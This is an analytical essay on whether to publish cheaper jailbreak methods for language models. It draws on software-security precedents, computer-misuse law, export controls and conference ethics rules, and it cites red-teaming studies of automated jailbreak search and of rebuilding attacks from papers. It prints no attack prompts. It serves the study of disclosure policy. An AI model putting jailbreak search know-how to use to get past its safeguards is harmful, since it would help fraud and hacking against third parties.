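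Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, still ranked Cobalt Strike as the most common malware family in its *Botnet Threat Update Jul - Dec 2025*, which covers a period months after Fortra's announcement. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2026* shows Cobalt Strike falling sharply and Sliver, a free, open-source rival, taking first place.

| | Earlier count | Latest count | Change |
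| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −2,341 |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +1,104 |
| Both together | 5,355 | 4,118 | −1,237 |

Sliver's growth offset nearly half of Cobalt Strike's decline. Penetration-testing tools as a group increased their share of the 20 most common malware families from 33.7% to 38.6%. Spamhaus leaves open whether the crackdown drove criminals away from Cobalt Strike or whether they changed tools for their own reasons.

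The crackdown probably made Cobalt Strike harder for criminals to use. It is much less clear that it prevented many attacks, and none of these companies measured that. Criminals who have to change tools lose some time and may end up with a worse one, but Sliver is free, so they don't have to steal it.

This part of the precedent is probably the most useful for jailbreaks because it doesn't depend on patches. If several equally efficient versions of a jailbreak are public, withholding another does little beyond changing which version attackers use. A researcher who gives a tool only to approved testers should also expect it to leak eventually, although delaying the leak can still help. For example, criminals were mostly using old copies of Cobalt Strike while paying customers had the current version.

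Enforcement would work differently for jailbreaks. The police could find cracked copies of the penetration-testing software because each one had to communicate with a server on the internet. A developer is in a stronger position than the police were when someone jailbreaks a model it hosts, since every request passes through its own systems. But when the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, there may be no traffic for anyone to see.

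### Who has to update

Kenna's timing results depend heavily on customers being slow to install patches, a delay that hosted AI models don't have. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google's and Microsoft's products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Repairs stayed ahead of exploitation throughout the two-year study for Google and Microsoft, but for only three of the 24 months for Siemens and WordPress. Kenna Security largely credits automatic updates and well-organised disclosure for the better results.

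Suppose someone publishes an exploit today and the maker needs 30 days to write a patch. If customers then update as fast as Google's and Microsoft's do, half of them are still vulnerable on day 52. If they update as fast as SAP's, half are still vulnerable on day 930. If the flaw is in a hosted model and the repair works, nobody is vulnerable after day 30. Publishing too early should therefore do less lasting damage for jailbreaks than for exploits in most software, provided the developer can make a repair that holds.

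That condition is often not met. When it isn't, the model's whole lifetime resembles the period before a patch, when Kenna's evidence against publication is strongest. The same is true of open-weight models.

The advice to wait after a patch also applies differently to hosted models. Kenna Security praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for withholding details for an extra 30 days so that customers could update. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so a similar delay would be useful only for checking that the repair works.

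People at risk from a software exploit can often protect themselves. A company that reads about React2Shell can update its servers that afternoon or switch them off. The victim of a fraud committed with a jailbroken model has no software to update and has probably never heard of the jailbreak. Publishing a jailbreak can warn the model's developer, but it helps the eventual victims much less than publishing an exploit helps the owners of vulnerable machines.

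The 15-fold figure is also hard to apply to jailbreaks, even if public code caused all of the increase. Attackers can run one exploit automatically against every vulnerable machine on the internet, so a single release can lead to millions of attacks. A jailbreak works on a handful of models and gives the attacker answers, which they usually still have to act on. The comparison is closest when the jailbroken model is an agent that can hack on its own, because a more efficient jailbreak can then lead to more break-ins with hardly any extra work by the attacker.

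Exploits also tend to become obsolete faster than jailbreak methods, some of which still work on newer models. An exploit usually works only on particular versions of one program, so fewer systems remain vulnerable to it as people update.

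## How software security decides which attack tools are acceptable

Security specialists argue over who should have exploits and penetration-testing software, but they publish faster fuzzers simply as improvements, even though criminals can use fuzzers too. Code-sharing sites and governments have also written rules for tools that can be used for both attack and defence. A tool that makes a known jailbreak more efficient would be easier to justify under some of these standards than others.

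### Why faster fuzzers are welcome

Fuzzers try many varied inputs to make a program fail. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the early 1990s, when Miller and colleagues gave random strings to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them. Many modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reached new code.

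OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run since 2016, does this for open-source software. A project's developers write small programs that pass inputs to their code. OSS-Fuzz builds the latest version of the project, once a day by default, and runs fuzzers on it across many machines. When an input causes a crash, the service works out which code changes could have introduced the bug and sends the developers a report. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz has helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. OSS-Fuzz covered 1,320 projects in August 2025.

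Speed matters because developers often fix these bugs much faster than anyone finds them. Shirai and colleagues cite a study of 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports in which the median bug survived 324 days in total but only two days after detection. If a fuzzer ten times faster cut the search from about 322 days to 32, a typical bug would last 34 days instead of 324. In another study they cite, the median wait for detection was only five days, perhaps because the study mostly measured bugs from recent changes, and the median repair took 5.3 days. The same speed-up would then save only four and a half days out of about ten.

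Kato and colleagues measure their system by how much fuzzing it needs to find one vulnerability. The system predicts which days' code changes are risky and schedules extra fuzzing for them. In a simulation, it used about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability, compared with 172 for a simpler rule. The effort needed per jailbreak, which some jailbreak papers report reducing, is nearly the same measure, but readers are much less likely to worry about the fuzzing result.

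One reason is that a faster fuzzer doesn't necessarily help an attacker catch up. *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes an empirical law, proposed by Böhme and colleagues, that finding the same bugs sooner takes proportionally more machines, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more.

Suppose each doubling of computing power reveals one more bug in a program. A fuzzer that is eight times as efficient then finds log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 more bugs for whoever runs it. If the program's owner has 1,024 machines and an attacker has one, the owner finds log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 more bugs than the attacker, both before and after the improvement. If they find the easy bugs in roughly the same order, the owner has already seen nearly everything the attacker will find.

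The attacker could still get lucky, because fuzzing is partly random. The law also may not hold exactly, since *UltraFuzz* reports more than proportional speed-ups from well-coordinated machines.

### Who searches, who repairs

The example works only if the owner searches for bugs first and fixes them. OSS-Fuzz makes this likely because developers enrol their own projects, and bug reports stay private until the bug is fixed or 90 days pass. The fixes are ordinary code changes, and OSS-Fuzz checks that the old crashes no longer occur.

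Turning a crash into a working attack also takes more work. Most of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds are not security vulnerabilities, and in one study that Shirai and colleagues cite, 52% mainly threatened a program's availability, for example by making it crash or run out of memory. To take over a computer, an attacker would still have to work out whether the bug gives any control over the program, and then write an exploit. AI is shortening this step because the strongest models can write exploits.

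Even in fuzzing, people can find bugs faster than volunteers can fix them. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that finding more bugs creates more work for open-source maintainers. In July 2026, Google therefore began attaching AI-written patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports on projects in C and C++, the languages where memory errors are most common. Google's engineers review each patch during the trial.

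DARPA, the US defence research agency, also combined cheap searching with repair when it ran a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that the finalists found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and presented this as a success. It released four of the seven systems immediately and promised the other three within weeks. Criminals could use the part of such a system that finds flaws, but defenders got a tool for repairing them at the same time.

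### Is a jailbreak search a fuzzer or an exploit kit?

Like a fuzzer, an automatic search for jailbreaks tries many inputs and keeps the ones that make the target fail. But a fuzzer finds bugs that still have to be turned into exploits, while the output of a jailbreak search is closer to that of an exploit kit. The search usually counts a prompt as successful only if the model gives a harmful answer, so whoever runs it ends up with a working attack.

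How much this matters depends on the harm. An attacker can use a fraudulent message or a piece of attack code immediately, but using instructions for growing a virus also takes a laboratory and the skill to work in it. Those instructions are more like a crash that reveals a software flaw than a working exploit.

The developer of a hosted model can search for jailbreaks first, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, and usually has far more computing power than an attacker. The comparison with software security is weaker for repair. In the 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports, the search took nearly all the time and the repair took two days, so a faster search removed most of the delay. Jailbreaks are often harder to fix than to find, and can't be fixed in open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A faster search doesn't make the repair any easier.

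A researcher could make a jailbreak search more like OSS-Fuzz by running it as a service. Developers would enrol their own models and receive the working prompts, while everyone else would see only a score. This would preserve most of the search's value for testing. The restriction would not work in a downloadable tool, because users could remove it from the code.

### GitHub's rule on exploit code

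GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, changed its policy on attack tools in 2021. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Updates Policies on Vulnerability Research, Exploits*, the change followed complaints from security researchers angry that GitHub had removed exploit code for a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software.

GitHub's first draft policy would have banned malware and exploits that supported "ongoing and active attacks" causing harm. SecurityWeek reported that most commenters disliked the draft, and that one complained GitHub was appointing itself as the police. After a month of discussion, GitHub announced a more permissive version in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

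GitHub's current rule, *Active Malware or Exploits*, permits code useful for both attack and defence, and GitHub assumes that people who post it mean well. The rule bans direct support for unlawful attacks, such as using GitHub to deliver malware to victims. If criminals abuse a legitimate project very widely, GitHub may restrict it, usually by requiring people to log in to see it. GitHub makes these restrictions temporary where it can, and owners can appeal.

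GitHub therefore judges a tool mainly by its actual use. Making a known attack more efficient doesn't break the rule, however large the improvement. Even widespread abuse of a jailbreak tool might not lead to a restriction, because the exception concerns attacks that use GitHub to distribute the code, and a criminal can download the tool once and run it elsewhere. The rule also covers only technical harms, such as downtime, data loss and physical damage. Fraud committed with a jailbroken model would probably fall outside it, though other GitHub rules might apply.

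A tool's packaging makes some difference to whether it is acceptable. GitHub also runs npm, a service that lets programmers install ready-made code with a single command, and it regards npm as a place for running software rather than for research. A researcher who posts a jailbreak tool's source code on GitHub can therefore rely on the research policy more easily than one who publishes an installable package on npm. This distinction makes sense for jailbreaks because easy installation helps novices more than it helps experts.

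### Intent and likely use in British law

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 sets two tests for when supplying a hacking tool is a crime. The first covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a tool and intends someone to use it for an offence such as unauthorised access to a computer. The second covers anyone who supplies a tool believing that such use is "likely", even if they don't want it to happen. Either offence carries up to two years in prison.

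An efficiency improvement adapts an existing tool, but under the first test this is a crime only if the person intends the tool to be used for an offence. Most researchers who publish a faster jailbreak have no such intent, so the second test matters more to them.

The Act doesn't define "likely", and a literal reading would cover almost any popular security tool. Suppose 10,000 people download a tool and each has a one in 1,000 chance of using it for a crime. We would expect ten crimes, and the chance of at least one is

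1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 99.995%.

Yet 99.9% of the users would be innocent. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, avoids this result by having prosecutors consider what the tool does and whether its supplier thought about who would use it. The guidance contrasts a closed, vetted list of security professionals with an open posting. Vetting customers, as Cobalt Strike's maker does, would therefore count in a supplier's favour. Prosecutors must also prove that the supplier believed, rather than merely suspected, that criminal use was likely.

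The guidance then lists five questions:

- Did someone develop the tool primarily, deliberately and solely to commit an offence under the Act?
- Is it available commercially on a wide scale, through legitimate channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial number of installations?
- How did the context of the offence compare with the tool's original purpose?

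Metasploit would do well on most of these questions, but a new research tool would do badly on the three about sales, legitimate use and installations simply because it is new. That seems unfair to researchers who improve a known attack, since their version might be no more dangerous than the established tool it replaces. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argued that researchers would be secure only if the law changed.

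How easy an attack is to run can affect the answers, even though it isn't among the questions. If a novice can run an attack that previously needed an expert, more of the people who download it may be criminals, and its author has more reason to believe they are.

One of the guidance's sentencing examples involves a teenager named Mudd, who wrote a program for overloading websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others. He and his customers carried out 1.7 million attacks. Mudd admitted offences under other parts of the Act, and the Court of Appeal set the sentence at 21 months. The case is good evidence that making a known attack easy to use can cause a lot of misuse, but it is weak evidence about researchers, because Mudd sold the program to attackers and joined in.

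Section 3A applies to tools for offences against computers, so it could cover a jailbreak that helps people hack but not one that only helps them grow a biological virus. The guidance cites a separate law against supplying articles for use in fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. It is less clear whether jailbreaking a chatbot is itself unauthorised access, since the user often has a valid account but ignores its terms.

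### The purpose of a program in German law

Germany added section 202c to its criminal code in 2007. It punishes people who prepare for data theft or interception by making, obtaining or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. The government argued that hacking tools were dangerous because they were easy to get from the internet and easy to use. This is close to the argument that more efficient jailbreaks are misuse uplift, but ease of use did not become the legal test.

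The law partly implements the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. The treaty describes a forbidden tool as one "designed or adapted primarily" to commit an offence (The Register, 2009). Security professionals feared that the German law would also cover their ordinary tools, and three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

The first ran a company that tested clients' security, sometimes with malware from anonymous hacking forums. The second was a computer science professor in Berlin who offered security tools on his website. He believed a few of his students used them illegally, and people had told him of actual cases. The third used Linux software that included nmap, a common program for examining networks.

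The court refused to hear the complaints because it found that the law did not threaten any of the three complainants. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) held that a tool falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it intending to use it for data crimes. That intention must also be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at criminals. Even a tool especially suited to crime isn't covered for that reason alone. The security company could use real malware because its clients had agreed to the tests, so its staff were not preparing a crime.

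The legal test is therefore purpose, and a tool's design and marketing are evidence of it. The law would not cover a researcher who makes a jailbreak a thousand times more efficient to test models, because making a tool more suitable for crime is not enough. It could cover a criminal who makes the same change to steal data, even though the tool would be equally useful to attackers in both cases.

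That shows that a legal test can be very different from a measure of uplift. The professor's website almost certainly helped a few people break the law, and the court still found no crime. Criminal law has good reasons to excuse people who mean no harm, but a reviewer trying to predict a release's effects can't rely on the author's intentions.

It is doubtful that section 202c reduced hacking. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that criminals could still get their tools from abroad and that the law would make defenders' work harder. The Register wrote that the law had not reduced the spread of hacking tools in Germany or anywhere else.

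### Export controls on intrusion software

Export controls depend on who receives a tool as well as what it does. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states (SIPRI, 2026) to coordinate their controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The agreement isn't legally binding, and members apply the controls through their own laws, but EU law makes the controls binding in every EU country.

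In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added export controls on "intrusion software". Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces them to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. To meet the definition, software must evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that the program follows instructions from outside.

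The members controlled the products that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They wanted to let researchers exchange malware samples freely while restricting the systems that companies sold to governments.

In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) objected that the Wassenaar Arrangement's new rules restricted the wrong software. They argued that the rules controlled tools researchers need to exchange, which find vulnerabilities and generate exploits automatically. They also considered the definition of intrusion software too broad. It covered Detours, a Microsoft code library that programmers use to monitor and repair software, because Detours changes how other programs run. Bratus and colleagues proposed instead controlling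 software that secretly sends data out of a computer, since surveillance depends on that.

This objection is especially relevant to efficiency improvements. The Wassenaar controls covered tools that produced exploits quickly, but not the exploits themselves. Of the four rules, these controls come closest to treating automation as the danger, and security researchers opposed them for that reason.

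When the United States proposed its own version in May 2015, the Commerce Department received almost 300 comments. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the main complaints. The rule covered more than its authors intended, required licences for ordinary security business and could cripple legitimate research. The government withdrew the proposal and asked the other members to change the text. They refused in 2016 but agreed to three changes in December 2017:

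- The control on operating intrusion software, or communicating with it, now applies only to products for "command and control" of it.
- The controls on technology no longer apply when people share it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
- Products that only provide basic software updates are exempt.

Tools for generating intrusion software stayed on the list. Hinck doubted that the changes had solved every problem, because some legitimate security tools aren't used for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks.

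The American rule, which took effect in March 2022, lets exporters send these products to most countries without a licence, but restricts sales to certain governments and to many private buyers in some countries. Exporters also lose this permission if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's consent. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) notes that the final version, in May 2022, added the same condition to a separate exception for encryption products, which exporters might otherwise have used as a loophole.

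A jailbreak tool would probably fall outside the definition of intrusion software. A model's safeguards are arguably protections, but a jailbreak usually changes what the model writes, not how the underlying program runs. A tool that makes an AI agent steal files from its user's computer would fit the definition better.

In the United States, even a tool that met the definition would be exempt if its authors published it, because the export rules don't apply to published software. If they sent it privately to a tester abroad instead, they might need a licence. British prosecutors take nearly the opposite view, and count posting a tool openly against the supplier but sharing it only with a vetted list of people in the supplier's favour. The British approach makes more sense for jailbreaks, because a tool that anyone can download reaches more attackers than one shared with a few testers.

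### The tests applied to a faster jailbreak tool

Suppose researchers make a known jailbreak ten times cheaper to run and post the tool openly for testing. None of the four rules limits how much the tool may reduce an attacker's costs.

| Standard | What it depends on | Whether lower cost matters | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing practice | Whether owners can search first and repair what they find | Yes, as a benefit to defenders | Good for a hosted model with a lasting repair, poor for an open-weight model |
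| GitHub's policy | Actual use in attacks | No | Allowed |
| UK section 3A | The supplier's intent, or belief about likely use | Only if it makes criminal use more likely and the supplier believes so | Probably lawful, but the open posting counts against the researchers |
| German section 202c | Criminal purpose, visible in design or marketing | No | Lawful |
| Wassenaar controls, as the US applies them | Design, then the recipient and known use | Only if the tool automates the production of intrusion software | Probably not covered, and exempt once published |

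## How conferences and authors decide what to release

GitHub's policy, British and German law, and American export rules would probably allow most faster jailbreak tools. The researchers who build the tools and the conferences that publish their papers therefore make most decisions about release. A conference can reject a paper, expect its authors to warn developers, or make them share their code. It has no power over researchers who post their work online without submitting it anywhere.

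### Rules at two security conferences

USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) are two of the four leading academic conferences on computer security. Both consider papers on attacks against AI models.

For its August 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages authors to include an appendix on ethics but no longer requires one. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper, including its implications, and the programme committee and its chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. They expect most papers to use established research approaches and need little ethical analysis, and they want to focus on cases with "new and/or substantive risk of harm". A faster version of a known jailbreak could belong to either group, because the approach is established but cutting the cost of an attack from $14,000 to $1,400 might well add a substantive risk.

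USENIX's 2026 rules were stricter. Authors had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their research and of their plans for after publication, and had included an appendix on the subject. The chairs could reject a paper without review if these statements were missing or inadequate. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that the ethics analysis had to be based on stakeholders, the people the work could affect. For a jailbreak paper, these would include the model's developer and possible victims of fraud or hacking.

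IEEE S&P 2027 requires authors to fill in an ethics field when they register a paper. They may write "None", although the conference encourages them to explain why. If a reviewer flags a paper, a research ethics committee of programme committee members examines it and may suggest that the chairs reject it. Authors who develop new tools, including "new modes of attack", should discuss in detail whether and how people could use the tools for harm. The previous call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, had ethics rules on vulnerabilities and human subjects but not on harm from attack tools.

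IEEE S&P also requires authors who find a vulnerability to disclose it to the developer by the deadline for answering reviewers' questions. Reviewers can treat missing this deadline as a reason for rejection. Under the 2026 timetable, a developer told on the last permitted day would have had 53 or 59 days, depending on the submission round, before the final paper was due. IEEE S&P publishes papers immediately after that. USENIX's 2027 call for papers sets no deadline for telling developers.

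Neither conference has a separate rule for more efficient versions of known attacks, and the wording of their rules may let such work avoid scrutiny. IEEE S&P's disclosure rule applies when research "identifies a vulnerability", and researchers who speed up a known attack can say that someone else identified the vulnerability long ago. They would find it harder to avoid the rule on new tools, since a much faster program is arguably a new tool even if the attack is old.

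USENIX's advice on machine-learning papers is the closest either conference comes to asking what resources an attack needs. In it, USENIX invites "novel" attacks, lists jailbreaks among its examples, and requires a threat model that covers how practical the attack is. This gives authors a reason to emphasise a large efficiency gain when they describe their contribution and to play it down when they discuss ethics. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the two passages.

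### What ethics rules have achieved so far

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examines ethics rules at the four leading security conferences, using 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers, including current and former members of the committees that apply the rules. When USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of how many authors had done something harmful.

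The researchers complained that rules differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Several warned that too many rules would lead authors to merely comply, getting language models to write their ethics sections. USENIX's decision to make the appendix optional avoids that problem but removes a prompt for authors who had not thought about misuse. Hantke and colleagues would prefer a steering group to coordinate policies across conferences, and have started a public wiki on research ethics.

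Two of the controversies that led to these rules concerned harm during the research itself. In one, researchers measured internet censorship in a way that might have endangered people under repressive governments. In the other, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project without its consent. Testing a jailbreak from one's own account puts hardly anyone at risk. Most of the danger comes after publication, when other people use the method, and reviewers have much less evidence about that later harm.

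Reviewers also usually see a paper too late to keep it secret. Both conferences let authors post a paper online during review. In the second round for IEEE S&P 2026, authors submitted papers on November 13 and heard the result on March 9. A jailbreak paper posted on submission day would have been public for 116 days before the committee decided whether publishing it was ethical.

### Rules that favour releasing code

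Conferences want authors to share code so that others can check and build on their results. USENIX requires every 2027 submission to include an "Open Science" appendix that says how to get the code and data, or why the authors can't provide them. If authors submit files that they could make public, USENIX accepts the paper only on condition that they publish them.

The rule allows exceptions, including one for "adversarial risk." USENIX asks authors who can't publish their files to give them to the reviewers if possible, and reviewers must keep them confidential. A jailbreak researcher can therefore have the code checked without releasing it. Under an earlier policy, USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who did not share their files publicly and permanently risked immediate rejection, even after acceptance.

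The exception for adversarial risk needs some scrutiny, because a group could also claim it to keep its code for its next paper, and reviewers would have trouble telling the difference. They could ask what the code would let an attacker do that the paper alone would not. If the answer is very little, the authors have no good safety reason to withhold the code, though they may have a reason to withhold part of the paper.

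IEEE S&P leaves authors freer to decide. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors of accepted papers to share their files but doesn't require it.

Confidential review creates a problem when reviewers work for AI companies. The IEEE S&P 2027 committee includes people affiliated with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A reviewer may learn of a serious jailbreak in their employer's model but be forbidden to mention it at work. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues discuss a software version of this dilemma, borrowed from earlier work on security ethics. They point out that the dilemma might never arise if authors planned from the start to tell the company themselves.

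### Eighty papers on language-processing security

Lent and colleagues also examined how often authors do tell companies. They read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 about attacks on language-processing models and defences against them. The papers came from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs some of the field's main conferences. Lent and colleagues say that authors at major venues must follow a code of ethics from the computing society ACM, but that the code is too general to settle every case.

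| What the papers did | Share of the 80 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Declared coordinated disclosure to the affected company | none |
| Contained no discussion of ethics | 51% (41 papers) |
| Mentioned that someone might misuse the work | 37% |
| Provided no usable code | 36% |

If these papers were a random sample, a count of zero would suggest that fewer than about 4% of all such papers declare disclosure. But Lent and colleagues could count only what authors wrote down, and some may have contacted a company without saying so. For many papers, there was also nobody obvious to contact, because they proposed a defence, attacked a model the researchers had trained themselves, or used an old model such as Google's BERT. That reason doesn't apply to the papers that attacked OpenAI's commercial models, which also declared no disclosure.

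The survey is also only indirect evidence about jailbreak researchers, because Lent and colleagues searched for other kinds of attack, such as planting a hidden weakness in a model or recovering private data from it. They mention one team outside the sample that reported a vulnerability to OpenAI and waited for the company to reduce the risk before publishing.

Authors disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Some who proposed defences said nobody could misuse them, while others warned that attackers might study a defence to get around it.

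Lent and colleagues' recommendations are:

- Plan for possible harm before starting a study, and consider the harm of not doing it.
- Test languages other than English, which appeared in 97% of the papers, and involve the people who speak them.
- Tell affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication, and say so in the paper.
- Release working code where appropriate, and otherwise explain why not.

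They also tell authors who decide not to release code to consider whether to publish the paper at all. This is stricter than USENIX's rule, which allows a paper without public code if there is a good reason.

The survey criticises authors both for ignoring misuse and for failing to release code. Lent and colleagues see missing code as a safety problem because criminals will make time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while busy defenders may not. This makes sense for a serious attack that criminals badly want, but less so for a small speed-up, which they too may decide is not worth rebuilding.

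Lent and colleagues say disclosure is harder for language models than for ordinary software because retraining may cost too much, an open-weight model may have no maintainer, and writing to companies individually takes more time as experiments grow. The last problem seems manageable. A study that tries 30 attacks on ten models from five developers tests 300 combinations but has only five companies to contact, although some companies have no proper channel for jailbreak reports.

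### Between full release and secrecy

Authors who don't want to publish everything have several options, which they can combine.

| Option | What it makes harder for attackers | What it costs defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning developers first | Nothing, unless a developer makes repairs before publication | Some of the authors' time |
| Delaying publication | Everything, until the release date | Testers outside the warned companies wait too |
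| Releasing code without prompts | Attacking without running the search | Testers have to generate their own prompts |
| Giving access on request | Getting the files anonymously | Testers whom the authors don't know may be refused |
| Splitting files into public and restricted sets | Using whatever is in the restricted set | Outsiders can't repeat the whole study |

Researchers who develop a faster attack have to choose carefully what to withhold. Suppose finding a working prompt costs $1,000 with the old method and $100 with the new one. If the researchers release the new code but withhold their prompts, an attacker saves $900. Also publishing the prompts would save the attacker only another $100. Withholding prompts therefore protects the public mainly when the search is still expensive after the improvement.

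*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes an automated system that attacks a model over several rounds of conversation. In 15 conversations with three leading models, the system produced four jailbreaks. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, withheld the successful prompts because exact copies could give attackers "operational uplift" without enough benefit to research. Researchers can ask the author for them.

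However, the published system includes the AI model that wrote the prompts. The whole experiment took 65 minutes, so someone with the four powerful data-centre GPUs it requires might produce similar prompts in about an hour. Withholding the original prompts therefore does little to stop a skilled attacker, though it still stops people who can copy and paste but can't run the system.

Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three companies before publication, because the weaknesses were already widely known. By that reasoning, almost no efficiency improvement would need to be reported to companies first. But a company could still learn from the report, for example that a known weakness still affects its current model. Warning the company also takes the author very little effort, although a long wait before publication would be hard to justify if the company had already decided not to act.

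Schwarz (2025), another independent researcher, was more cautious. *Unvalidated Trust* describes 41 patterns of weakness in systems built on language models. Schwarz contacted the affected companies and prepared two sets of files. The public set contains the test procedure, scoring rules and edited prompts. The restricted set contains full transcripts, which only the companies and the paper's reviewers can see, on condition of confidentiality.

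Schwarz also offers these readers a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the restricted files. Anyone who later receives the files can repeat the calculation, and a different code would show that the files had changed. This makes it harder for an author to alter the evidence after a dispute begins. A matching code doesn't show that the original experiment was sound, so reviewers still need to read the transcripts.

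For a faster jailbreak, the public set could include the models tested and the resources a successful attack needed before and after the improvement. Customers and regulators could then see how much easier the attack had become, while the method and code stayed in the restricted set. Independent testers, however, would have to trust the reviewers or apply for access. The author would also have to decide who should get access, which is a lot to expect of someone working alone.

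Conferences can help authors delay publication. USENIX normally publishes papers from its first 2027 round after the final versions are due on January 14, but authors can ask it to wait until the conference opens on August 11. That delay of nearly seven months is much longer than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend. Most of it is unnecessary if a developer can block the attack in a few weeks. Delaying publication also doesn't protect downloaded copies of open-weight models, however long the delay.

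### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

Releasing a paper without its code used to leave attackers with a good deal of work. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues report that software turned published attacks into running code in an average of 28 minutes. For five of these attacks, the rebuilt versions succeeded 66.5% of the time on average when the software had only the paper, compared with 86.3% when it also had the original code.

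Withholding code therefore still makes a fairly small difference. If each try had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 1.5 tries with the version built from the paper and 1.2 with the original code. Few people ready to commit a crime would give up over that. Five attacks is a small sample, and complicated attacks may be harder to rebuild. But software that writes code keeps improving, so the gap will probably shrink.

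Using a paper also takes less skill than it once did. A criminal who couldn't have written the program may now be able to have software write it, although they still have to run it and make use of the answers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that making known attacks easier to reproduce may lower the barrier to misuse.

Defenders can use the same kind of software to rebuild attacks, so they also lose less when authors withhold code. A tester who once needed a week might need an hour. This weakens Lent and colleagues' argument that withholding code favours criminals because they have more time to rebuild it. It strengthens their suggestion that authors who think the code is too dangerous to release should reconsider publishing the paper as well.

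If an efficiency improvement is dangerous enough to restrict, authors now need to leave the essential details out of the paper as well as keep the code private. They could publish the measured saving and give the rest to developers and reviewers. This would be excessive for most improvements, which save attackers little. Withholding these details would also make the paper much less useful to other researchers and perhaps harder to get accepted, since USENIX and IEEE S&P judge papers partly on originality and scientific quality.

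Delaying publication is still useful because software can't rebuild an attack from an unpublished paper. Developers used to have two periods in which to act, one before publication and another while attackers worked out how to use the paper. The second may now last less than an hour, so developers need to finish their repairs during the first, which could be less than two months under IEEE S&P's rules.

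### A tenfold speed-up at both conferences

Suppose a research group improves a public jailbreak so that finding a working prompt on a leading hosted model costs $100 instead of $1,000. The attack exploits the same weakness as before. The group has the code, 200 working prompts and a paper describing the method, and is choosing among three ways to release them.

| Release plan | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE S&P 2027 |
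| --- | --- | --- |
| **Open:** publish everything, warn nobody, and say only that the attack was already public | Meets the rule on code; reviewers may ask for more about ethics | Falls short on harm from new tools; reviewers may also object that nobody warned the developer |
| **Closed:** warn the developer and discuss possible harm, but keep the code secret without explanation | Breaks the rule on code | Probably acceptable, since sharing code is optional |
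| **Partial:** warn the developer, discuss possible harm, publish the code, and explain why the prompts are secret | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable |

The open plan has a better chance at USENIX. Reviewers there could decide that speeding up a known attack is an established approach that needs little ethical analysis, especially if several tools already do the same job efficiently. But they could also decide that a tenfold efficiency gain creates a substantive risk and reject the paper, since the call for papers gives them that discretion. At IEEE S&P, the group would have to explain how people could use the tool for harm, and a reviewer could send the paper to the ethics committee.

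On a strict reading, IEEE S&P's disclosure rule doesn't apply to the group, because the vulnerability isn't new. But the developer may have considered a fix less urgent when the attack was less efficient, so the group would do better to warn the developer anyway.

The closed plan fails at USENIX because the authors didn't explain why they withheld the code. They could easily fix this by citing adversarial risk and giving reviewers the code in confidence. IEEE S&P would want them to explain the possible harm, but not why the code is missing.

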